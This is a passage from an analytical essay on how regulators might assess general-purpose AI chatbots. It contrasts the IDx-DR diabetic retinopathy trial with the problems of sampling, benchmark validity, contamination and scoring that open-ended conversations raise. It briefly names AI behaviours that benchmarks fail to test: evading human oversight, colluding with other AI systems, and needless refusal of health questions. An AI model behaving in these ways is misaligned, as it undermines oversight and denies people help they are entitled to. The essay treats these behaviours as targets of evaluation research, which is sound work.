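# External safety assessment of general-purpose AI models: why tests built for narrow classifiers do not transfer, and what could replace them

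## How a narrow medical classifier is tested before sale

An external safety assessment of an AI product is an examination by a regulator, or another party independent of the developer, to find out whether people can use the product without undue harm. Medical regulators have most of their experience with narrow classifiers, which take one kind of input, such as a photograph of the retina, and assign it to one of a few fixed categories, such as "disease" or "no disease". A general-purpose model, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a foundation model, can perform many different tasks, and many companies build products on it. One such product is a chatbot, which lets people converse freely with the model and includes the instructions, tools and safeguards its maker has added. Armoundas and Singh (2026), in *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations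 for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, explain that a classifier selects among predefined outcomes, while generative AI produces new content. Whether the classifier test can carry over matters in practice because developers now adapt general-purpose models for medical uses. In August 2026 the FDA, which regulates medical devices, asked for public comment on how to judge the resulting products in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

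### The steps of the test

The test starts from a written statement of the product's intended use, which covers the purpose, users and setting for which the manufacturer offers it. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) ties intended use to the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it, so a disclaimer does not settle the matter. Armoundas and Singh give the example of OpenAI, which states that ChatGPT is not a medical device. They write that in both the United States and the European Union, labelling, claims and functions determine whether a product is a medical device, regardless of the vendor's terms.

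The intended use of a narrow classifier is easy to state. The company IDx built IDx-DR to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Health care providers use it to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and they use it with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. The American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) lists the two results the software can return: more than mild retinopathy, so refer the patient to an eye care professional, or a negative result, so screen again in 12 months.

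The testers base three further decisions on the intended use. They define the target condition, the exact state the product has to detect, including which borderline cases count. They recruit a sample of the kind of patients the intended use specifies. And they choose a reference standard, the accepted method of establishing the true state of each case. Every patient then gets a result from both the product and the reference standard, and the people who apply the reference standard do not see the product's result.

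Each patient now falls into one of four cells of a two-by-two table. A patient with the condition counts as either a correct alarm or a miss, and a patient without it counts as either a false alarm or a correct all-clear. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the product flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it clears. Neither number is very informative alone, since a product that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

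Both rates come from a sample, so testers attach a confidence interval to each. If they repeated the whole trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The interval's width depends on the number of participants behind that rate. A trial with thousands of healthy participants and twenty sick ones would estimate specificity precisely but sensitivity only roughly. Testers also set the pass mark before anyone sees a result, by writing down the values the product has to reach and the statistical rule that will decide whether it has reached them. Otherwise a company could look at its results and then pick a standard that they happen to meet.

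### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR that followed this procedure. A pivotal trial is the study that provides the main evidence in an application to a regulator. Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices across the United States. All were at least 22 years old and had diabetes, but had no symptoms of eye disease and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

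At each practice, existing staff who had never photographed an eye before operated the system after four hours of training. They took two pictures of each eye, and the software checked whether the pictures were good enough. If they were not, the operator could retake them, for up to three attempts in all, then dilate the patient's pupils with eyedrops and make up to three more. Once the pictures passed the check, the software returned a result within seconds.

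The reference standard used better equipment and more skilled people. A certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a different camera and did an optical coherence tomography scan, which measures the thickness of the retina. Three experienced readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded such pictures for clinical trials, placed each eye on an established severity scale by majority vote. A patient counted as diseased if the worse eye reached level 35 on that scale or showed macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

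IDx paid for the trial, but contractors controlled the software and the data while it ran. One contractor locked the software before the study began, held the results and images in escrow, and denied IDx access to the system until the data were final. Another managed and audited the sites. The FDA, which had advised on the endpoints, statistics and design, judged the evidence after the trial.

Of the 900 people, 892 completed all the procedures, and 819 of those entered the main analysis. According to the paper, 40 of the other 73 lacked a completed grading from the reading center, and the software rejected the pictures of the remaining 33 as inadequate. (The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, at one point divides the 73 into 35 and 38.) The table below breaks down the 819.

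| | Reading center: disease | Reading center: no disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR: detected | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR: not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The columns give an observed sensitivity of 173/198 (87.4%) and an observed specificity of 556/621 (89.5%). The headline figures differ slightly because they come from a prespecified statistical model, which estimated sensitivity at 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity at 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The pass marks were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

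The system passed under the trial's rules, but those rules were a little more lenient than the pass marks suggest. To pass, the data had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The higher values of 85% and 82.5% were the performance the designers hoped to see and used to calculate the number of patients. The whole interval for specificity lies above 82.5%, but the interval for sensitivity reaches down to 81.8%. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the system catches more than four in five cases, but leaves open whether it catches more than 85%. This design is not improper, but a reader who sees "87.2% (>85%)" could easily conclude that the trial showed a sensitivity above 85%.

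Including the patients left out of the analysis could lower the measured sensitivity. For the 40 without a completed grading, Abràmoff and colleagues ran a worst-case calculation that assumed the missing grade always contradicted the software. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which still passes the formal test. The 33 patients with inadequate pictures included 10 with the disease. Counting those 10 as misses would make sensitivity 173 out of 208, or about 83%. That would be harsh, because under the label, clinicians should retest such patients or send them to an eye specialist. But it shows that sensitivity depends on how one counts the cases in which the product gives no answer.

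Most of the cases the system missed were less severe. It flagged every participant at severity level 43 or above, including all 16 with the proliferative form, the most advanced. It was less reliable on oedema at the centre of the retina, where it flagged 16 of 19 patients (84.2%). With so few cases, the confidence interval is wide, from 60.4% to 96.6%.

In earlier studies that the paper cites for comparison, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly reached average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same severity scale. The FDA's summary also reports a small repeatability study in which 24 participants were each imaged ten times, with three operators and two cameras. The software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them and nine times out of ten for the other.

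### What the numbers mean for a given population

A clinician who has just received an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the patient has the disease, which neither rate expresses. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right. The negative predictive value is the share of all-clears that are right. Both come from reading across the rows of the trial table, where 173 of 238 alarms (72.7%) and 556 of 581 all-clears (95.7%) were right. *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review on the website of the American Academy of Family Physicians, gives the same values with the qualification that they hold at a prevalence of 24%, the share of trial participants who had the disease.

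Predictive values change with prevalence, even if the software performs exactly as before. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease, with a system whose sensitivity is 87% and whose specificity is 91%. The system flags 87 of the 100 patients with the disease and wrongly flags 81 of the 900 without it, so about 52% of its 168 alarms are correct. If only 1% of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the system would flag about 9 of the 10 with it and wrongly flag about 89 of the 990 without it, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

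| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 87 | about 9 |
| False alarms | 81 | about 89 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 52% | 9% |

The general formula, with every quantity written as a fraction, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

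When the disease is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because even a small error rate among many healthy people produces many false alarms.

The trial's prevalence depended partly on how its organisers recruited. To find enough patients with the disease, they switched partway through to seeking out people with high blood sugar, who are at greater risk. Of the 819 participants, 319 were recruited this way. By the paper's counts, 97 of the other 500 (19.4%) had the disease. At that prevalence, with the headline sensitivity and specificity, about 69% of alarms would be correct, a few points less than the figure in the FDA's summary.

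Sensitivity and specificity can vary somewhat from clinic to clinic, as prevalence does, even when the software is the same. The software flagged every severe case in the trial, so the misses were patients nearer to the line between "mild" and "more than mild" or patients with oedema. A clinic with many borderline patients would therefore see a lower sensitivity than a clinic whose patients arrive with advanced disease. The trial's analysis corrected specificity for the special recruitment but did not correct sensitivity, even though 101 of the 198 diseased participants had been recruited that way. It found no significant link between blood sugar and sensitivity, so any distortion is probably small.

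Measured sensitivity and specificity also depend on the reference standard. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* summarises a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91%, and its specificity from 85% to 94%, depending on the grading standard used. A claim that a system is 87% sensitive is therefore incomplete without the patient group, the condition and the reference standard.

### How the FDA admits such devices to the market

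The FDA sorts medical devices by risk into three classes, with controls growing stricter from Class I to Class III. High-risk devices need premarket approval. A device of low to moderate risk that resembles one already on the market can use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to the older one, its "predicate". If a device of low to moderate risk has no predicate, the manufacturer files a De Novo request. Most of the lowest-risk devices need no review before sale.

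IDx-DR had no predicate, so IDx filed a De Novo request in January 2018. The FDA granted it on 11 April of that year, making IDx-DR the first device in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician reading the images. The decision also created a new Class II category, the retinal diagnostic software device, with rules for every later device in it. Under the text in force in August 2026, as given in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), manufacturers must test under the expected conditions of use and report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, each with a confidence interval. They must also measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera, provide a training programme, and have a protocol that describes what degree of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The label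 must summarise the trial and its patients, and warn against using the device to screen for other diseases.

The trial supports that last warning. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. It was designed to detect a different disease, and its good results for that disease don't measure what else a specialist might have noticed in the same photographs.

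Later products have followed the same path. A newer version of IDx-DR went through the 510(k) route in June 2022, based on a comparison with the original. According to Innolitics, the new version could give a result for 95.18% of patients, compared with 96.35% for the old one. A competitor, AEYE-DS, received clearance that November. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) presents three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients, again with a reading center as the reference standard, so the method is still in use.

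When the FDA authorized IDx-DR, it considered the consequences of each kind of error as well as the device's sensitivity and specificity. A false alarm sends a patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes ought to see once a year anyway. A miss can delay treatment, but retinopathy progresses slowly, and the next screening may catch it. The agency accepted a miss rate of roughly one in eight and a false-alarm rate of roughly one in ten because it knew what the errors were and what would follow from them. It might well have refused a device with the same error rates for a disease that kills within weeks.

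### Five conditions behind the safety claim

A safety claim of this kind is a forecast. The reasoning is that because IDx-DR made errors at certain rates among 819 people in 2017, it will make them at about the same rates among the patients clinics screen later, and that errors of that kind are tolerable at those rates. This reasoning depends on five conditions, which the retinal system meets well, though not perfectly. For chatbots, each condition needs to be examined, and some may hold for certain products or uses but not for others.

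1. The inputs form a population that testers can sample. For IDx-DR an input is a set of four photographs from one type of camera, and the patients are adults with diabetes in primary care. Ten practices can supply a reasonable sample of those. Without a population there would be nothing for a percentage to be a percentage of.

2. Testers can score each answer as right or wrong. IDx-DR gives one of two verdicts, and the reading center supplies the verdict to compare it with. Some disagreement among experts does no great damage. Of the 19 patients whose scans showed oedema at the centre of the retina, the reading center's graders had spotted it in only 6 from the photographs alone, yet the system's overall sensitivity barely changed when the authors counted the scans as well (85.9% instead of 87.2%).

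3. The harms that matter are frequent enough to count. A missed case is the main danger of a screening test, and the trial recorded 25 of them among 198 patients. A harm that struck one user in a hundred thousand would in all likelihood not have appeared among 819 participants at all.

4. The product that the testers examined is the product that people use. The contractor's lock secured this during the trial. After the sale, IDx has to follow a protocol that specifies which changes oblige it to go back to the FDA, and a predetermined change control plan, in which the agency approves specified changes in advance, loosens that arrangement without giving it up.

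5. Use resembles the test. Newly trained staff operated the system in ordinary practices, and the label ties later users to the same camera and the same kind of patient. The setting makes a measurable difference: an almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points above the result in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a more demanding reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients.

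## What a test set can represent when use is open-ended

Every input in the IDx-DR trial was a set of retinal photographs of an adult with diabetes, so the organisers could say which population their participants represented. A message to a chatbot, by contrast, can be about anything, in any of dozens of languages. It can be three words long or include a forty-page contract. Its meaning also depends on earlier messages, so "Is it safe to double it?" might refer to a cake recipe or a blood thinner.

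Earlier turns in a conversation cause a second difficulty because the chatbot wrote half of them. A retinal photograph stays the same whichever program analyses it, but a user's fourth message responds to the chatbot's third reply and would have been different if another chatbot had replied. Testers therefore cannot collect whole conversations in advance and use them unchanged for every product.

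Most testers avoid this problem by using single messages. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. To limit computing costs, it left out any that needed more than one turn. Fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of how people and the system interact, according to a count cited in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

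### Whether the range of inputs is too large

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA said that methods for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not be appropriate" for generative devices (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Its reason is that those methods rely on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and the range of both may now be too large for such testing to be practical. The agency also wrote that it may be unreasonable to evaluate "every conceivable input" (quoted in DHInsights, 2026, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*). It is therefore considering an assessment inspired by the way clinicians qualify.

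The number of possible conversations is, by itself, a weak reason to doubt that a test set can represent a chatbot's use. Testers did not try IDx-DR on every possible retina either. The precision of a random sample depends on how many cases testers draw and hardly at all on the size of the population, which is why a pollster needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. If testers could draw 1,000 conversations at random from all those a chatbot will ever have, and could score each one, they would know its overall error rate to within about three percentage points, however varied the conversations were.

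The size of the test set does matter once testers want more than an overall average. The average error rate could be low even if the rate is high for, say, questions about pregnancy in Vietnamese. Fifty topics, 20 languages and three conversation lengths make 3,000 groups. Scoring 200 conversations in each would take 600,000 judgements and still leave a margin of error of up to seven percentage points either way in every group. The FDA's worry about practicality is reasonable when testers want results for each group.

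The larger obstacle is that testers may be unable to sample at random from all the conversations a chatbot will ever have. This could be because nobody has said what the product is for, because nobody yet knows what people will ask, or because the questions change as people get used to the product. These problems have different remedies.

### No intended use to fix the population

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its lack of a fixed use. The model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however its developer places it on the market (definition quoted in Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre). Weidinger and colleagues observe that developers often leave generative systems underspecified on purpose,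 which makes it hard to say precisely what a test should measure. In slides on generative AI in health care, the FDA likewise lists the difficulty of defining a product's intended use when inputs and outputs are open-ended.

When a model has no defined intended use, testers have to pick their own mixture of questions, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer to 1% of everyday health questions and to 10% of questions about combining medicines. If 5% of the test questions are about combining medicines, the overall error rate is 1.45%. If half of them are, it is 5.5%. Both figures are correct, so if a regulator compares two chatbots tested on different mixtures, the difference in their error rates might come more from the mixtures than from the chatbots.

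### A population nobody knows before release

A company can avoid that problem by stating a use, such as answering questions from adults who take blood thinners. That use defines a population of questions, but testers can't sample from it yet because people will only ask those questions once they have the chatbot. By contrast, people with diabetes existed before IDx-DR did, and IDx could find them in clinics. Testers can ask patients to write sample questions, but patients may write differently for a researcher than they would during a nosebleed that won't stop.

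Drugs pose the same problem. Weidinger and colleagues note that off-label use, meaning use for unapproved purposes or patients, is nearly impossible to anticipate before a drug is on the market, especially in groups that the trials barely covered. Chatbots are probably easier to use in unanticipated ways, since they don't require a prescription.

### A population that moves as people learn

Prevalence differs between clinics and can change over the years, but how well the software analyses a patient's retina has no effect on the retina. With a chatbot, the quality of the answers affects what people ask next. Someone who gets a clear explanation of a blood test may then upload a scan, and after that ask whether to stop a medicine. In the example above, good answers to easy questions could by themselves raise the share of questions about combining medicines from 5% to 30%. The overall error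 rate would then rise from 1.45% to 3.7% with no change in the software.

New features have a similar effect. Burden and colleagues point out that access to web search or a calculator lets a model do tasks it could not do before, and people will presumably use it for those tasks.

Some users also learn to get round the safeguards. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, warns that expert adversaries may circumvent fixed benchmarks. A random sample of last month's conversations is poor evidence about such people, who choose their inputs because the model fails on them.

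### What a benchmark score supports

Developers usually report benchmark scores and rarely draw a sample from a population of uses. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task that stands in for the phenomenon, and the metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

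With 29 expert reviewers, Bean and colleagues examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences. They treat the items in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, the same reasoning that supports a clinical trial. But only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. Designers relied entirely on easily obtained data in 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly in another 27.0%. The reviewers illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger ones.

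Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, whereas the FDA's rules for retinal software require a confidence interval for every rate. A model that gets 90% on 1,000 randomly drawn questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 92%. This interval accounts only for chance in which questions the testers drew from their source. It does not account for any difference between the source and what users will ask, and a larger test from the same source would narrow the interval without reducing that difference.

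A benchmark score therefore shows what share of the test items a model answered correctly under the test conditions. It also supports comparisons between models given the same test in the same way. If the designers sampled the items at random from a defined range of tasks, the result extends to that range. Concluding that a product is safe for the public requires further evidence about what the public does with it. Averaging many benchmarks does not supply that evidence. Burden and colleagues reject such averages because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a blind guess is right.

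### Whether the test measures the property in its name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for properties that nobody can check directly, such as personality. It mattered less in the retinal trial, because a reading center could establish whether each patient had the disease. No equivalent body can establish whether a model gives safe medical advice.

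In 2023 an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US Medical Licensing Exam. According to DHInsights, headlines took this as a sign that human clinicians would soon be obsolete. The score was good evidence that the model could answer exam questions, which typically describe a patient in a paragraph, include the facts that matter and list possible answers. But a worried person writes two lines and may leave out that she is pregnant. To advise her safely, the model then has to ask her or tell her to see a doctor today, and a multiple-choice exam gives it little opportunity to do either.

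The same exam is better evidence about a human candidate than about a model, because the human will normally also have examined patients under supervision. A person who can answer hard questions about heart failure can nearly always also notice that a patient has left something out. Evaluators cannot assume that these abilities go together in the same way in software. They could check by comparing many models' exam scores with the safety of the advice those models give to real people, which would test what psychologists call predictive validity.

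Another check is whether tests described as measuring the same thing agree. If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on their 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concern safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. They ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how closely each pair of rankings agreed.

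Rankings from safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly, so a buyer who sees a high score on one safety benchmark can't assume a high score on another with the same label. The benchmarks may still be good, since two designers can have different but defensible ideas of what "safety" covers. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because their rankings often agreed as closely between groups, such as knowledge and reasoning, as within them.

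BBQ, a set of questions that probe for social stereotypes, was the clearest case of a doubtful label. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning benchmarks than to their ranking on other bias benchmarks. A higher BBQ score may therefore only mean that a new model is better at reasoning. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

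### Contamination and saturation

Benchmark scores can also become less meaningful over time. Contamination happens when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out, and its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) gives the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH as examples, and cites a study that found signs that many leading models had memorised test items. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 confirms that the model's training included data from both benchmarks. That data need not have been test questions, as benchmark designers often publish practice questions too. But an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell how much of it comes from memorisation.

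Reusing old test items makes contamination more likely. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks in their review took items from earlier benchmarks. Contamination was impossible in the retinal trial because a contractor locked the software before anyone took the photographs.

Designers have two main defences. They can keep some questions secret. The industry group MLCommons does this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark that Vanschoren describes as mixing public and private prompts to prevent gaming. But outsiders cannot check whether the secret questions are any good. Designers can also keep writing new questions, an approach that *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) adapts to safety tests. This keeps the test current, but comparing this year's model with last year's requires running both on the new set.

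A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Bean and colleagues report that standard benchmarks now saturate quickly, and Desai and colleagues had to check each of their benchmarks for saturation before they could trust the rankings. Vanschoren expects static safety benchmarks to become obsolete as models advance, and suggests that the authorities review them every six months. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, was not yet saturated in 2025, when many models still failed on more than 10% of its prompts.

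Saturation matters less for a safety claim than for a ranking. If IDx-DR had caught 99% of cases, saturation would not have been a problem, because the trial's purpose was to establish whether the device was good enough. A near-perfect score on a chatbot benchmark would be just as welcome if the items were as hard and varied as what users bring. If the items are easier, a model with a near-perfect score can still fail often in use.

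### What the common benchmarks leave out

A set of benchmarks can also miss a danger altogether. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", such as escaping human control or helping people build biological weapons. The accompanying Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that developers must evaluate. Prandi and colleagues set out to measure how much of this list the usual benchmarks cover.

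They first searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks the companies report. From these they chose five that seemed relevant to the Code, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled each question in a sample of 597 with every item on the Code's list that it tests. Three AI models then labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels best matched the experts', labelled the whole collection.

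The researchers calculated the share of each benchmark's relevant questions that fell under each heading, then averaged the shares across the six benchmarks so that the largest would not dominate. One question can fall under several headings, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Concern in the Code of Practice | Questions | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
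| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
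| Failing to coordinate, or conflict, with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The large numbers are somewhat suspect. Most of the "hallucination" questions come from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and the grader treated any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making it up. The labels for Humanity's Last Exam also look odd. The grader assigned 1,852 of its questions to hallucination, 1,852 to a tendency to use capabilities harmfully and 1,855 to unreliability, which suggests that it gave one block of questions the same set of labels. BBQ supplies 96.4% of the bias questions, but its accuracy score may reflect reasoning more than bias.

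The zeros are more convincing, since even a grader this generous put nothing under those five headings. But they apply only to these six benchmarks. The researchers' survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic also report results on SecureBio, a biological test not among the six. The researchers also acknowledge that companies commission specialised, often confidential evaluations from outside organisations such as METR and Apollo. The study therefore does not prove that nobody tests for loss of control, but it does show that a regulator who relied on these well-known public scores would have no evidence about it, however many questions the models had answered.

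Vanschoren reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing the available safety benchmarks, in a study that does not represent the Commission's position. He considers these benchmarks a useful complement to capability tests, because a model that is not among the most capable can still have harmful tendencies, and he suggests that both kinds of result could help decide which models pose systemic risk. But he describes safety benchmarks as immature and limited in coverage, and says tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an especially early stage. He doubts that a simple numerical score can establish a complete risk profile, and he calls red teaming indispensable. In red teaming, human experts search for inputs that cause harmful behaviour.

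Several of the Joint Research Centre's editors also wrote *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), which gathers about 100 publications on the limitations of benchmarks. Their scepticism and Vanschoren's are therefore not entirely independent, although his study supports using safety benchmarks more than one might expect from that background.

### Sampling real conversations

Defenders of the classifier test can answer much of this by pointing out that once a chatbot is in use, the company's logs contain its actual population of inputs. Testers can draw conversations from those logs at random. Weidinger and colleagues see promise in two such efforts: WildBench, a benchmark that the Allen Institute for AI built from real users' requests, and Clio, a tool with which Anthropic studies how people use its chatbot.

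Testers can improve on a plain random sample by stratifying. They divide conversations into groups by use, called strata, test each group separately, and weight the results by how common each use is:

overall error rate = (share of use 1 × error rate in use 1) + (share of use 2 × error rate in use 2) + …

Testing each use separately lets testers draw extra conversations from an uncommon but dangerous use, then give it its proper weight in the total. If questions about combining medicines rise from 5% of use to 30%, the company can put the new share into the formula and recalculate the total as 3.7% without running another test. A regulator can also avoid weights by setting a separate pass mark for each use, which solves much of the problem of having no single intended use. The September 2026 dashboard applies a related idea to public benchmarks. It groups the evidence by type of systemic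 risk and lets users change how it combines the scores.

The method works less well for a first release, when there are no logs. Logs from an older product can help, but they reflect what that product was good at. If it refused to discuss medicines, people will have stopped asking, and its logs will contain few such questions even if the new product will attract thousands. Reweighting also assumes that the questions within each stratum stay much the same. If people who used to ask about two common painkillers start asking about chemotherapy, the old error rate for "combining medicines" no longer applies. Reviewing conversations after release can reveal such changes, but only after people have been exposed to any resulting errors.

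Long conversations are hard to test even with good logs. Testers can give a new model the first message of an old conversation, but the user's second message was a response to the old model's reply. They can keep the old replies, which tests the new model on conversations it might never have got into, or have another model play the user, though that model may not imitate people well. The company also holds the logs, so outside assessors have to trust its choice of conversations unless they can draw the sample themselves.

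Burden and colleagues describe a way to predict how a model will perform on tasks that appear in no log. Their procedure, ADeLe, uses an AI model to rate how much each task demands of various abilities, such as logical reasoning or searching for relevant information. The testers run the model under assessment on a large set of rated tasks, over 16,000 in the existing collection, and measure how its success rate falls as the demands rise. They define its ability in an area as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To predict its performance on a new task, they rate the task's demands and feed the ratings into a statistical model trained on the earlier results.

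Burden and colleagues report that the predictions routinely reach an AUROC of 0.85 or higher. At 0.85, about 85% of the time, the procedure gives a task the model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions are useful because they extend test results to tasks that nobody had thought of. But a procedure can rank tasks well and still misjudge how often the model will fail overall, which is what a regulator needs to know. Burden and colleagues proposed ADeLe to decide whether a model is capable enough to count as general-purpose under EU law. A model that can answer a question safely may still answer it unsafely, so a forecast of ability alone cannot support the safety claim.

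## Scoring answers that have no single right version

Even with a fair sample of conversations, testers have to decide whether each reply was right. For IDx-DR this was easy, because the software could return only two results and the reading center supplied the correct one. A chatbot writes several paragraphs, and two very different replies can both be good.

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight since he carried the shopping in an hour ago, and asks what he can take for indigestion. A heart attack can feel like indigestion, so he should call an ambulance. The table describes four replies he might get.

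| Reply | Merit | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now and explains why | Accurate and urgent | Omits that he should not cancel the call if the pain eases |
| Describes heartburn, muscle strain and heart disease, and suggests seeing a doctor this week | Every statement about the causes is true | Far too little urgency |
| Tells him to call an ambulance, and to take one of his wife's heart tablets while he waits | Right urgency | The tablets could be dangerous for him |
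| Gives cheerful advice about diet, then mentions an ambulance in the last line | The right instruction is there | The tone makes it easy to ignore |

A two-by-two table needs one verdict per reply. Testers could check only whether each reply told him to call an ambulance, which would give three correct alarms and one miss. That count is useful, but it leaves out the harmful advice about his wife's tablets. If testers instead count any fault as a failure, all four replies fail, and the one that omitted a detail gets the same score as the one that told him to wait until later in the week.

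### Needless alarm, needless refusal and severity

Now suppose a healthy 20-year-old asks about a chest muscle that has been sore since he did a hundred push-ups yesterday and hurts only when he presses on it. Telling him to call an ambulance would also be an error, because it would frighten him and occupy a crew that somebody else may need. Refusing to discuss the soreness would be an error too, particularly if he has no doctor to ask. A test that counted only harmful statements would give both responses good scores, and it would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused every health question.

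Published results seldom measure these errors separately. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI Overviews that Google's Gemini model writes above search results. On 413 questions about emergency referral, the overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time. That figure does not measure how often the overviews alarm people who ask about something minor. *InclusionMed* (2026), by the InclusionMed Collaboration, compared 22 models on medical benchmarks. Its refusal rate combines answers that a provider's safety filter blocked with unresolved technical failures, so readers can't work out how many refusals were needless.

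Errors also differ in severity. Suppose chatbot A raises a needless alarm in 2% of conversations and misses an emergency in 0.1%, while chatbot B's rates are 0.5% and 0.4%. B has the lower total error rate, 0.9% against 2.1%. But if a needless alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency as 20, A causes 4 units per 100 conversations and B causes 8.5. Someone has to choose that weighting, because testing cannot determine it. The FDA made a similar judgement about IDx-DR when it considered the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm, but it had only two kinds of error to weigh.

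### Rubrics written by physicians

A model's exam essays are hard to score in a way that others can replicate, because essays are traditionally marked by hand (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*). An early automatic method counted the words a reply shares with a reference answer. Such scores often correlate poorly with human judgement on biomedical tasks (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research*). They can also fail on negation, because "not correct" contains the word "correct".

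Rubrics are now the main substitute for a single right answer. A rubric lists what a good reply should or should not contain and assigns points to each item. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios* reports 48,562 criteria.

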